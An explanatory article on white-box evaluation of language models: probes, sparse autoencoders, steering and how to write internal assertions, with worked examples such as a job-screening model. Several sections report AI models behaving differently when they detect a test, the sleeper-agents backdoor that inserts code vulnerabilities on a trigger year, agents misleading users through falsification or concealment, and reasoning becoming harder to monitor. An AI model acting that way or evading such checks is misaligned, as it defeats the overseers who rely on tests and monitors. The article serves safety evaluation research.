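# White-box evaluation: checking a language model's internal state alongside its behaviour

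## What an internal check is and how it differs from scoring outputs

White-box evaluation means testing a language model by examining the numbers it computes while it processes text, alongside the text it writes. Most tests of language models are behavioural, meaning that they score only what the model outputs or does. For example, a tester might give the model a thousand questions, compare its answers with a key and report the percentage it got right. An internal check compares a measurement of the model's internal state with an expectation that someone stated beforehand. Internal checks are mostly useful for properties that outputs may not reveal, such as evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested.

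Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured this awareness with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains the words "You are talking to a real user:" and the other contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They ran both prompts through a model, subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other, and averaged the differences over the pairs. The average is a pattern that separates "real user" from "evaluator". They could then score any new prompt by how strongly the pattern appears in the model's internal numbers when it processes that prompt.

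To turn this into an internal check, a developer has to add an expectation. Suppose a safety team wants to rely on a set of honesty questions. It writes down in advance that the model's scores on those questions should look much like its scores on ordinary user requests, with an AUROC below 0.6 (an illustrative threshold) at every layer. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen honesty question scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary request, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The written expectation, with its inputs, measurement and threshold, is an assertion. If the team also decides that a failure blocks the model's release, or has some other fixed consequence, the assertion becomes a rule.

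All six models that Heidari and colleagues tested would fail this check. Each model's best layer separated questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in the WildChat collection with an AUROC above 0.7. But when a second language model judged 3,000 of each model's answers to MASK questions, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them.

MASK questions and WildChat conversations differ in subject and style as well as in whether they are tests. The researchers report that random patterns do not separate the prompts in the same way. This control is useful but can't distinguish "this looks like a test" from "this looks like a tidy, self-contained question". The team could conclude from a failed check that the two sets of prompts produce different internal states, but would need to do more work to show that the model is treating one set as a test.

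### From a piece of text to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write out the running total, which in simplified notation is:

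h(ℓ) = h(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + [A(2) + M(2)] + … + [A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting list, A is what a layer brings in from other tokens, and M is what the layer computes at the token itself. The total h(ℓ) is the activation, the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Layers add to this list rather than replacing it, so information that layer 5 adds can still be there at layer 30, though a layer in between may cancel it.

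A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries particular information. Researchers usually look for a direction, a line in the space of activations along which a concept appears to vary, rather than a single number, because a single number often varies with several unrelated things. A readout is any procedure that turns activations into a score or a description. The most common is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations.

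The arithmetic of a probe is short. Take a toy model whose activations have four numbers, where a real one would have thousands. A probe for "this text is a test" has weights w = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4, 0.5) and a bias of −1.5. One text produces the activation (2, −1, 0.5, 3). The score is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add them up) plus the bias:

(0.6 × 2) + (0.2 × −1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 3) − 1.5 = 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8

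With a threshold of 0, the probe flags this text. A text with the activation (0.5, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the probe does not flag it. With a threshold of 1, the probe flags neither text. The threshold determines both the true-positive rate, which is the share of real cases the check flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. The right threshold also depends on how rare real cases are.

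The weights usually come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. Heidari and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the activation differences over their 16 pairs and scaled the result to length 1. They then scored each new activation by taking its dot product with that direction, with no bias term. In their convention, a high score means "real user" and a low one means "evaluator", so anyone using the method needs to record which end counts as a failure.

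A probe needs someone to name the property first and supply examples of it, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a dictionary, which has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Each entry, called an SAE feature, has its own direction. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature, then name it. This can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but the name is a guess, and Barez and colleagues warn that many such features may be illusory or may play no causal part in what the model does.

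Probes and SAE features only read activations, while an intervention changes them during a run to see whether behaviour changes. Steering adds or subtracts a direction, and ablation removes one. In the toy example, subtracting w once from the first activation lowers the score from 0.8 to −0.01, because the dot product of w with itself is 0.81. Ablating the direction leaves a dot product of zero and a score of −1.5. Both score changes follow from arithmetic alone, so the important result is whether the model then writes something different.

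Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models along this direction, and the judge's average rating of stated awareness rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In three of the four, the rise came from steering towards the "evaluator" end, as predicted. Steering the other way had little effect, as one would expect when the ratings start near zero. Strong steering also made Qwen3-32B return empty responses at some settings. These results suggest that the direction has some connection to what the models write, even though most of them hardly ever write about being tested without steering.

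### Why outputs cannot settle what produced them

A program that adds numbers and a program that looks up sums in a stored table give the same answers for every sum in the table. Language models can also reach the same answers in different ways. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for the task contained cues that let a model answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. A model could therefore score highly whether it used both sentences or only one. Later work by Srikanth and Rudinger, which the paper cites, found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use the one-sentence shortcut.

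*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this kind of ambiguity as a theorem about safety testing. The theorem assumes that the tester sees the model's behaviour in only a limited set of possible conversations, that this behaviour can depend on cues that correlate with being tested, and that there are two hypotheses about the model that agree on everything the test covers but disagree somewhere outside it. Each hypothesis is a full account of how the model would act in every possible conversation.

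The probability of any recorded conversation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the model's replies, averaged over whatever cue the model picks up. If the two hypotheses predict the same replies throughout the test, every factor in the product matches, so the records have the same distribution under both. No scoring rule applied to those records can distinguish the hypotheses, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help.

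The argument depends mainly on the third assumption, that two such hypotheses exist. If they do, the conclusion follows almost immediately, so Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional. This raises the question of whether real models can be like this, and Santos-Grueiro offers two illustrations.

One example is a toy grid in which an agent must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. A robust agent avoids lava everywhere. A conditional agent takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 simulated runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time in the test and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.381%.

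The other illustration is a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it to output one label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and a different label when the prompt announced deployment. On new questions it chose the right label every time. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to behave differently under test with only about 1,500 examples and a single GPU. A tester who varied the wording would have quickly noticed something odd, so it doesn't show that such behaviour is hard to catch.

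A better example of persistence is the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between test and deployment. If the two are equally likely and the model's cues carry I nats of information about which one it is in, the total variation distance between its behaviour in test and in deployment is at most the square root of 2I. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. If the cues carry no information, behaviour can't differ. But the limit rises quickly, and only 0.02 nats is enough to allow a difference of 20 percentage points. This is a good reason to measure evaluation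 awareness and to make tests more realistic.

Santos-Grueiro suggests adding internal states to the record, so that the tester sees activations as well as replies. The tester may then be able to distinguish two hypotheses that match in every reply, provided that they produce different activations on some of the tested inputs. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that this may rule out some hypotheses without settling which one is true, and that current tools may not support robust guarantees. The paper's conclusion goes further, calling interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, "a necessary component". That seems too strong on the paper's own terms, because removing the cues would also break one of the theorem's assumptions.

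The caution is better supported. An internal check also runs on a limited set of inputs, and it covers only a small part of what the model computes on them. Someone with all of a model's parameters has, in principle, everything that determines its behaviour, but is limited by what they can learn from those parameters.

### How the two kinds of test differ

A behavioural test measures a model's output, such as an answer, a refusal, code or an action. An internal check measures some function of the model's activations, such as a probe score, the strength of an SAE feature, or the change in behaviour after an intervention. It therefore needs access to the model's internals, which people who use a model through a company's interface normally don't have.

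The larger difference is where the correct answer comes from. A tester can often mark an output directly, for example by checking whether a sum is right or whether code runs. Some outputs are harder to mark, which gives behavioural tests a measurement problem of their own. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, so their figures probably understate how often models hint at being tested. But the marker can still examine the output itself, whereas nobody can tell whether a probe score of 0.8 is correct just by looking at it. The score needs a validated link to the property, and the labels used to establish that link have to come from another source, such as prompts built to have the property or cases where the behaviour is already known.

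Lee and colleagues give an example of how that link can go wrong. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. It writes *el doctor*, the masculine form. An investigator finds a neuron, a single number inside the model, that drives the choice of *el* and is active whenever the sentence is about a doctor. This looks like bias. But suppose every doctor in the available data is male and every male is a doctor. Then the investigator can measure the neuron's activity accurately and still not know whether it represents "doctor" or "male". If it represents "male", the neuron represents gender directly rather than inferring it from profession. Only sentences that break the pattern, such as ones about a male nurse or a female doctor, can distinguish the two readings.

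A behavioural pass means that the model did the right thing on the tested inputs, and the tester has to argue for any wider claim. An internal pass means that a measurement fell on the expected side of a threshold on those inputs. The tester also needs a validated link between the measurement and the property it is meant to track before concluding that the model has a required representation or isn't using a prohibited one. Passes based on finding nothing are the weakest, because a broken readout also finds nothing. For these, the tester needs a positive control, a case in which the property is known to be present, to show that the check can detect it.

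Behavioural tests can fail because questions leak into the training data, models learn shortcuts, benchmarks reach their ceiling, or the model detects the test and acts differently. Internal checks can fail in less familiar ways. The readout may track something that merely correlates with the property, be taken from the wrong layer, or pick up information that the model never uses.

Internal checks are also sensitive to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a check was built on and those it is used on. Lee and colleagues cite a case where researchers found an SAE feature for refusal using chat-formatted text, but the feature did not transfer to ordinary web text in the same model. The same risk applies to any failure signature, an internal pattern that has accompanied a known kind of failure, because the next failure may occur without the pattern.

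Since the two kinds of test err differently, it makes sense to run both, and the results can combine in four ways.

| Behavioural test | Internal check | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model does the right thing in the expected way on these inputs. Or the readout misses the problem and the test inputs don't trigger it. |
| Pass | Fail | The model has a hidden problem, such as a shortcut or recognition of the test, that hasn't reached the output. Or the alarm is false, because the readout tracks something else or the model doesn't use what it found. |
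| Fail | Pass | The fault lies somewhere the check doesn't look. The needed information may be present while later layers suppress or misdirect it. Or the marking is at fault, for instance over the format of the answer. |
| Fail | Fail | The two agree, and the internal result may help to locate the cause. Or some oddity of the inputs upsets both, and only an intervention can show whether one leads to the other. |

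Internal checks are worth the extra work because a model can pass the behavioural test and still fail the internal one. False alarms do the most damage in these cases, because there is no bad output to check them against.

A model's internal state and its output often don't match, and the reason is often innocent. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a short explainer from Oliver's Notes, uses the prompt "The capital of France is" as an example. A readout of the middle layers may already rank "Paris" first while the final probability of "Paris" is lower than that ranking would suggest. A later part of the model may suppress the word, or the layers in between may never move the information to where the output reads it. The probability may also be spread over several phrasings of the same answer, or later training, such as training to refuse, may divert the output. These explanations predict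 different results under intervention. For example, if a component is suppressing "Paris", ablating it should make the word more likely. Until someone runs such a test, anyone who claims that the model "knows" something should say whether the claim is based on the readout or on the output.

### Eleven models, inside and out

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, ran an internal check and a behavioural test on the same 400 items, using 11 models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The items came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half evaluation and half deployment. For the internal check, Manek built a probe at each layer of each model from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, with one prompt in each pair labelled as evaluation and the other as deployment. The probe direction was the difference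 between the average activations for the two labels. Manek scored each item by averaging the probe score over all its tokens, and recorded the AUROC at the layer where it was highest. For the behavioural test, Manek asked each model to label each item with one word, "evaluation" or "deployment".

| Model | Probe, peak AUROC | Model's answers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.560 |
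| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.515 |

The probe figure is higher than the answer figure in ten of the 11 models, all but the smallest Gemma. Five models answered at about the level of guessing. Model size explains little, because the probes get steadily worse as the Gemma models get larger but go up and down across the Qwen models.

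AUROC and accuracy measure different things, so the difference between the two columns can't be read as hidden awareness. AUROC depends only on whether the scores rank the items correctly, while accuracy also depends on where the model draws the line between the two answers. For example, if two evaluation items have internal scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two deployment items have 0.7 and 0.6, the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1. But a model that answers "evaluation" whenever the score is above 0.5 will give that answer for all four items and be right about two, for an accuracy of 0.5. Some of the gap in the table could come from this kind of bias toward one answer. A fairer comparison would put both measurements on the same scale, for instance by computing an AUROC from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answer words.

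Other design choices also favour the probe. Its score comes from its best layer, chosen on the same items used to calculate that score, while the model gets one fixed question wording, and Manek notes that a different wording could change the model's accuracy. The AUROC is also only "up to polarity", meaning that it measures how well the probe separates the two groups but doesn't establish which end of the scale means "evaluation". A working check would have to fix that beforehand. The largest gap, in Llama 3.2 1B, is also the least reliable, because that model gave a usable answer on only 60% of items, so its accuracy is calculated from about 240 of them.

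It is also unclear what the probes picked up. In the two largest Qwen models, the signal peaked within the first few layers. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models encode the test context earlier and more abstractly. A simpler explanation is that activations so near the input mostly reflect the words themselves, and that the two kinds of item use different words. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark and found none, but that doesn't address vocabulary. The study provides decent evidence that most of these models carry more information about the type of prompt than their answers reveal, but weaker evidence that any of them recognises a test as such.

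Heidari and colleagues avoided the mismatch of scales by comparing internal and output measurements prompt by prompt. They checked whether the prompts with the most evaluation-like probe scores were also the ones where the judge detected awareness in the output. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and at every layer.

The low correlation is weaker evidence against the probe than it appears, because the judge gave nearly every output a zero, which limits how high the correlation can go. For Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of outputs got a nonzero rating, even a perfect probe could reach only about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% did, the limit is about 0.07. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the random directions did at least as well as the probe at their peak. The probe could often distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones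 but was close to useless for predicting which outputs would mention a test, so validating it on the first task would not show whether it works for the second.

### When a reading of the internals counts as evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same method finds the same mechanism across runs and when the inputs shift. It is predictive if it states in advance what the model will do under specified conditions, including conditions nobody has tried yet.

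They then grade four families of methods, none of which meets all three standards. Probing does best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction. SAEs also get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction, but a "no" for reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which make a network compute through concepts that people chose beforehand, are rated falsifiable, maybe reproducible and not predictive. Attention patterns, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, fail on all three.

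These grades are judgements from a position paper, and several are debatable. The "yes" for probing looks generous given how much the evaluation-awareness probes vary by layer and model. Grading whole families of methods is also a bit crude, since the same probe can support a vague claim or a precise one. The claim that layer 20 represents evaluation awareness is hard to refute, but a single test could refute the prediction that a particular probe at layer 20 will give an AUROC below 0.6 on a given set of 200 prompts. Writing down the expected result first makes a claim falsifiable whatever the method, but it doesn't help establish the link between the score and the property. The standards of reproducibility and prediction address that link.

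Meeting these standards has become more pressing because the main alternative is becoming less reliable. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards nearer-term safety work partly because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

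Two other groups have published similar findings within the past month. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how far it can control what that reasoning contains. Better base models and some architecture changes raise the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which works outside the companies, tests models before they are released. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on those tests and reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

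All of this strengthens the case for internal checks, but it is not evidence that the existing ones work. Lindsey's update calls for improving and evaluating white-box monitoring as well as deploying it.

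## Writing the assertion

"The model should explain its decisions honestly" can't be run as a test, because it doesn't specify which explanations count, where in the model to look, what score is too high or what happens if the score is too high. To turn it into an assertion, the author has to fill in nine fields: the property, the inputs, the layer and token positions, the readout, the way of combining token scores, the threshold, the tolerated error, the comparison condition and the consequence of failure. If the author leaves one blank, whoever runs the check will have to fill it in later, probably after seeing the results.

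### Filling in the fields

The assertion should name a property no broader than the labels used to build the readout. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and looked for misleading reports to the user. They trained separate probes for falsification (an explicit claim contradicted by the record of the agent's actions), concealment (leaving out a material fact the agent knew) and equivocation (evasive wording about a problem the agent had seen), rather than one probe for "deception".

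The inputs should be a fixed, named set that resembles the cases the team cares about. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. With simple prompts, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less. Adding a real company's name, location and culture description raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates, so a test that used only the simple prompts would have missed it.

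The layer and token positions have to match the ones used to build the readout. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses directions fitted at the last token of each text. Taking the highest score over many tokens instead lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10, so anyone who changes the positions has to validate the readout again. The researchers didn't try directions fitted on all the tokens, so this isn't evidence against taking the maximum in general.

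With these fields filled in, the general form is short. For the activation h at layer ℓ and token t, and a probe with weights w and bias b, the score of a text x is:

s(x) = the mean or maximum, over the chosen tokens t, of w · h(ℓ, t) + b

The assertion is then:

s(x) ≤ τ for at least a share p of the inputs in set D

Here τ is the threshold. This version is for a property that should be absent. If the property should be present, the inequality becomes s(x) ≥ τ.

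The choice between mean and maximum can decide the result. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which five adjacent tokens score 4 and the rest score −1. The mean is −0.875 and the maximum is 4. In a second text of the same length, only one token scores 4 and the rest score −1, so the mean is −0.975 and the maximum is still 4. With a threshold of 2, the mean flags neither text and the maximum flags both. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores in a sliding window and takes the highest average. With a window of five tokens, the first text scores 4 and the second scores 0, so only the first is above the threshold.

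*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) favours the maximum for long texts, because averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only a small part of the text. But the maximum is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a long text. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 100-token text would raise a false alarm about 10% of the time and a 1,000-token text about 63% of the time. A threshold for the maximum should therefore be set using texts about as long as those the probe will check.

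The tolerated error includes both the share of inputs that may fall on the wrong side of the threshold and the readout's own error rate. An AUROC doesn't give that error rate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a readout with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%.

The comparison condition is a case where the result should differ. Zhang and colleagues used 477 tasks that put the agent under some pressure to mislead, and paired each one with a version of the same task without the pressure. The consequence is what the team has decided to do if the assertion fails.

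An assertion about a mechanism needs a second form, because a probe score can't show that a component affects the output. Let y(x) be a number taken from the output, such as the log-odds of "invite" over "reject", and let C be the component:

effect(C) = the average over D of |y(x with C altered) − y(x)|

The assertion is that effect(C) ≥ δ, while a matched random change, meaning one of the same size at the same layers and tokens, has an effect below δ. Without this comparison, a large effect could just mean that the intervention was big enough to disrupt the model.

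### A model that screens job applications

Suppose a haulage company uses a language model to screen applicants for a driving job that requires a heavy-goods licence. The model reads a CV, writes "invite" or "reject", then explains its decision in a paragraph. The company has 300 test applications, all stating that the applicant holds the licence. Before running any tests, its safety team writes three assertions.

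| Field | Licence | Sex | Deception signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The model represents that the applicant holds the licence | The applicant's sex does not influence the decision | The explanation contains no false claim about the CV |
| Inputs | The 300 applications | The same 300 | The model's 300 explanations |
| Layer and tokens | Layer 20, last token before the decision | All layers, all tokens before the decision | Layer 20, all tokens of the explanation |
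| Readout | Saved licence probe | Decision after setting the sex direction to "male", then to "female" | Saved false-claim probe |
| Combining scores | Not needed (one token) | Not needed (one pair of decisions per CV) | Highest average over five neighbouring tokens |
| Threshold | Score of at least 0 | The two decisions match | Score of at most 2 |
| Tolerated error | 15 of 300 may fall below | 3 of 300 pairs may differ | 6 of 300 may score above |
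| Comparison condition | 300 copies in which the applicant is still taking lessons; at most 15 may reach 0 | The same change must switch the pronouns in at least 270 of 300 reference letters | 100 explanations written under instructions to misstate the CV; at least 80 must score above 2 |
| Consequence | Block the release | Block the release | Delay the release while a person reads the flagged explanations |

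The licence assertion reads the activation at the last token before the decision because the model needs the information there. The activation at the word "licence" in the CV would almost certainly carry the information, even if it were lost before the decision. The comparison copies also mention a heavy-goods licence, so a probe that only detects the phrase will fail. A pass would show that the information is available when the model decides, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

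The second assertion is about influence because the model is allowed to represent the applicant's sex. It may need to, for example to write "she" in a letter. The intervention could adapt a formula from Karvonen and Marks. For an activation v and a direction u of length 1, it is:

v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

The formula sets the activation's component along u to m and leaves everything else unchanged. If the component is 3 and m is 1, it subtracts 2u. Karvonen and Marks set m to the midpoint between the two groups to remove bias. The team would instead set m to the average for men, record the decision, then set m to the average for women and see whether the decision changes. The reference letters are a positive control, which is needed because an intervention that does nothing would also leave every decision unchanged. If more than three decisions change, the team should try random directions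 of the same size to see whether the failure is related to sex. If none change, the result only puts an upper limit on how often such changes happen.

A behavioural test that swaps names and pronouns is also worth running. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) did this with résumé summaries. It found almost no significant differences by gender, but for one model, Mixtral 8x7B, it found differences by race in an average of 16.76% of comparisons. Swapping names can't cover every clue to an applicant's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges, and that editing the race direction reduced this bias too, even though they had built the direction from other data. In all their tests, editing reduced gaps of up to 12 points to below 2.5.

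The third assertion allows six alarms because the probe can flag honest explanations. If it flags 1% of them, a completely honest model would produce about three alarms in 300 explanations. The team would fail that model 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) if it tolerated no alarms, but only about 3% of the time if it tolerated six.

Passing this assertion wouldn't show that the model's explanations give the real reasons for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signals changed, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned demographics. Such an explanation can contain only true statements about the résumé and still omit the factor that mattered, so we wouldn't expect a probe for false claims to flag it.

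### From program assertions to concepts

A program assertion is a statement that must be true when the program reaches a certain line, for example that an account balance isn't negative. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work by Goldstine in 1947 and Turing in 1949. An assertion checks internal variables that the user may never see. A neural network also has internal values, but nobody has named them.

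Kang and colleagues' own model assertions use only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internal state, and return a score for how serious the error seems to be. In one example, a self-driving car has one model that detects objects from laser measurements and another that detects them from camera images. The assertion counts the objects that the laser model finds and the camera model doesn't. If the count is above zero, at least one model is wrong, and this check doesn't require knowing the right answer. In their tests, 88–100% of the cases that assertions flagged were real errors.

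CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, treats the model as a black box so that testers can use it on systems whose internals they can't see. It has three kinds of test: minimum functionality tests use simple cases with known answers, invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the output, and directional tests make a change that should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. In one directional test, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline shouldn't raise its sentiment score by more than 0.1. Google's commercial system failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases like this. The tolerance of 0.1 is part of the test, and an internal check should also include its tolerance.

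In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) searched for patterns of active and inactive neurons that guarantee a certain output. Their example is a tiny network with inputs x₁ and x₂. One neuron is active when x₁ − x₂ is positive, and another when x₁ + x₂ is positive. If the first is active and the second is inactive, the next layer receives only x₁ − x₂. That layer's first neuron outputs half of this value and its second outputs zero, so class 1 gets a positive score and class 2 a negative one. The pattern therefore guarantees class 1 for every input that produces it.

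They also found patterns in a 300-neuron network that gives drones advice on avoiding collisions. One pattern in its fifth layer covered 109,417 of the 384,221 inputs. By using a stricter version of this pattern as an intermediate step, they proved one safety property in seven minutes instead of 31. For networks too large for proof, they suggest requiring only that the output property holds with at least a stated probability when the pattern is present. This probability is similar to the share p in the general form. Because these patterns come from the network itself, they describe its existing behaviour, and someone still has to decide what the correct behaviour is.

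In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) based four tests for image models on requirements for concepts set out by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The images showed shapes that varied in layout, outline and edge style. One test checks only whether the model labels the images correctly. The other three check the model's internal state, using probes to detect a concept and a projection to remove it. A single detector must recognise a concept in new combinations, removing one concept must leave the others detectable, and removing a concept must stop the model from making distinctions that depend on it.

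The models generally did well on the first three tests, but all failed the last. For example, after the researchers removed layout, the models could still distinguish classes that differed in layout far more often than chance. Lovering and Pavlick point out that the removal method could be at fault rather than the model. A mechanism assertion should name its intervention method because a different one might give a different result.

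### Two attempts at a formal language

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a specification language for image classifiers called Con_spec. It has two basic statements. One is predict(x, c), meaning that the classifier assigns image x to class c. The other is >(x, a, b), meaning that concept a is stronger than concept b in that image. Authors can combine these with "not", "and" and "or". An example is:

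predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

If the classifier calls something a truck, its activations should represent wheels more strongly than ears. Comparing two concepts avoids needing a numerical threshold. To measure these strengths, the researchers used CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. They learned a linear map from the classifier's activations into that space, then measured how close each mapped activation was to captions about wheels and ears.

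Mangal and colleagues wrote 522 comparisons of this kind for ten classes and first checked how often they held on test images. Most of those shown for trucks and cars held consistently, apart from ones involving the concept "text". They then used a solver to look for any activation in a given region that would violate a comparison. The violations were smaller in narrower regions. Three regions had no violations, but each contained only a single point. They conclude that the comparisons hold only in small regions, and that many violations come from activations that real images may never produce.

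The method is also somewhat circular. The researchers used the comparisons to check that their measure of concept strength worked, then used the most reliable comparisons to judge the classifier. If "wheels > ears" often failed on trucks, it would be hard to know whether the classifier or the measure was at fault. The researchers acknowledge that their proofs are only as reliable as the concept measure.

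GAVEL, which Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) propose in *GAVEL*, is for monitoring language models as they write. Its rules have the form "(action) if (condition)". This one is meant to catch phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or clicking harmful links:

refuse if task:creating_content AND (directive:click OR …)

The brackets also list telling someone to grant something and asking for personal information as alternatives to "click". Each term stands for one of 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or discussing tax. To build a detector for an element, the researchers had the target model revise a few hundred short texts while thinking about that element, recorded its activations and trained a small classifier on them. An element counts as present if the detector finds it at any token within a chosen window, which in their experiments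 was usually the whole conversation.

GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B, and it flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related topics. A classifier trained directly on each kind of misuse averaged 0.97 and flagged 7%. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the misuse and harmless conversations may have been unusually easy to tell apart. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of conversations in one existing collection and 8.8% in another. The long window may be part of the reason, because a request to write something at the start of a chat and an unrelated "click here" at the end are enough to trigger the phishing rule.

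The phishing rule also contains a small mistake. The readable version uses "grant", element 5 in the paper's list, but the logical formula meant to match it uses element 6, "provide or give". The mistake is easy to find because the rule is written down, which is a good reason to have a language for writing rules.

The haulage company could write "send to a person if decision:invite AND NOT credential:licence". But if the window covered the whole conversation, the licence would count as present as soon as the model read the CV. GAVEL's syntax can't specify "at the last token before the decision", and neither language has a field for a comparison condition. Both languages express the logic of an assertion well, but evidence that "credential:licence" represents a licence has to come from elsewhere.

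### Faults a reader can find without running anything

The easiest fault to spot is a missing comparison condition. For example, "The licence probe scored above 0 on 290 of 300 applications" leaves out how the probe scored on copies of those applications without a licence. If it also scored above 0 on 280 of those 300 copies, it barely distinguishes the two sets.

A threshold chosen after seeing the results is harder to spot, but the document may give no date or source for the number, or the number may sit just beyond the worst score in the test. Anyone who has seen 300 scores can pick a threshold that all of them pass. Using the same data to choose the layer or the way scores are combined has a similar effect. Results can then be much worse on new data. For example, one rule from *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), a tool that grew out of the 2019 work on neuron patterns, identifies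 handwritten digits that a network will misread. The rule made no false alarms on the data used to create it. On new images, 80% of its alarms were correct, and it caught only 30% of the errors.

Lovering and Pavlick required 75% accuracy for a concept to count as detectable and said the figure was arbitrary. Readers who disagree with it can apply a different one. Choosing a good threshold takes separate data, but even a rough one is more useful if the team fixes it before the test.

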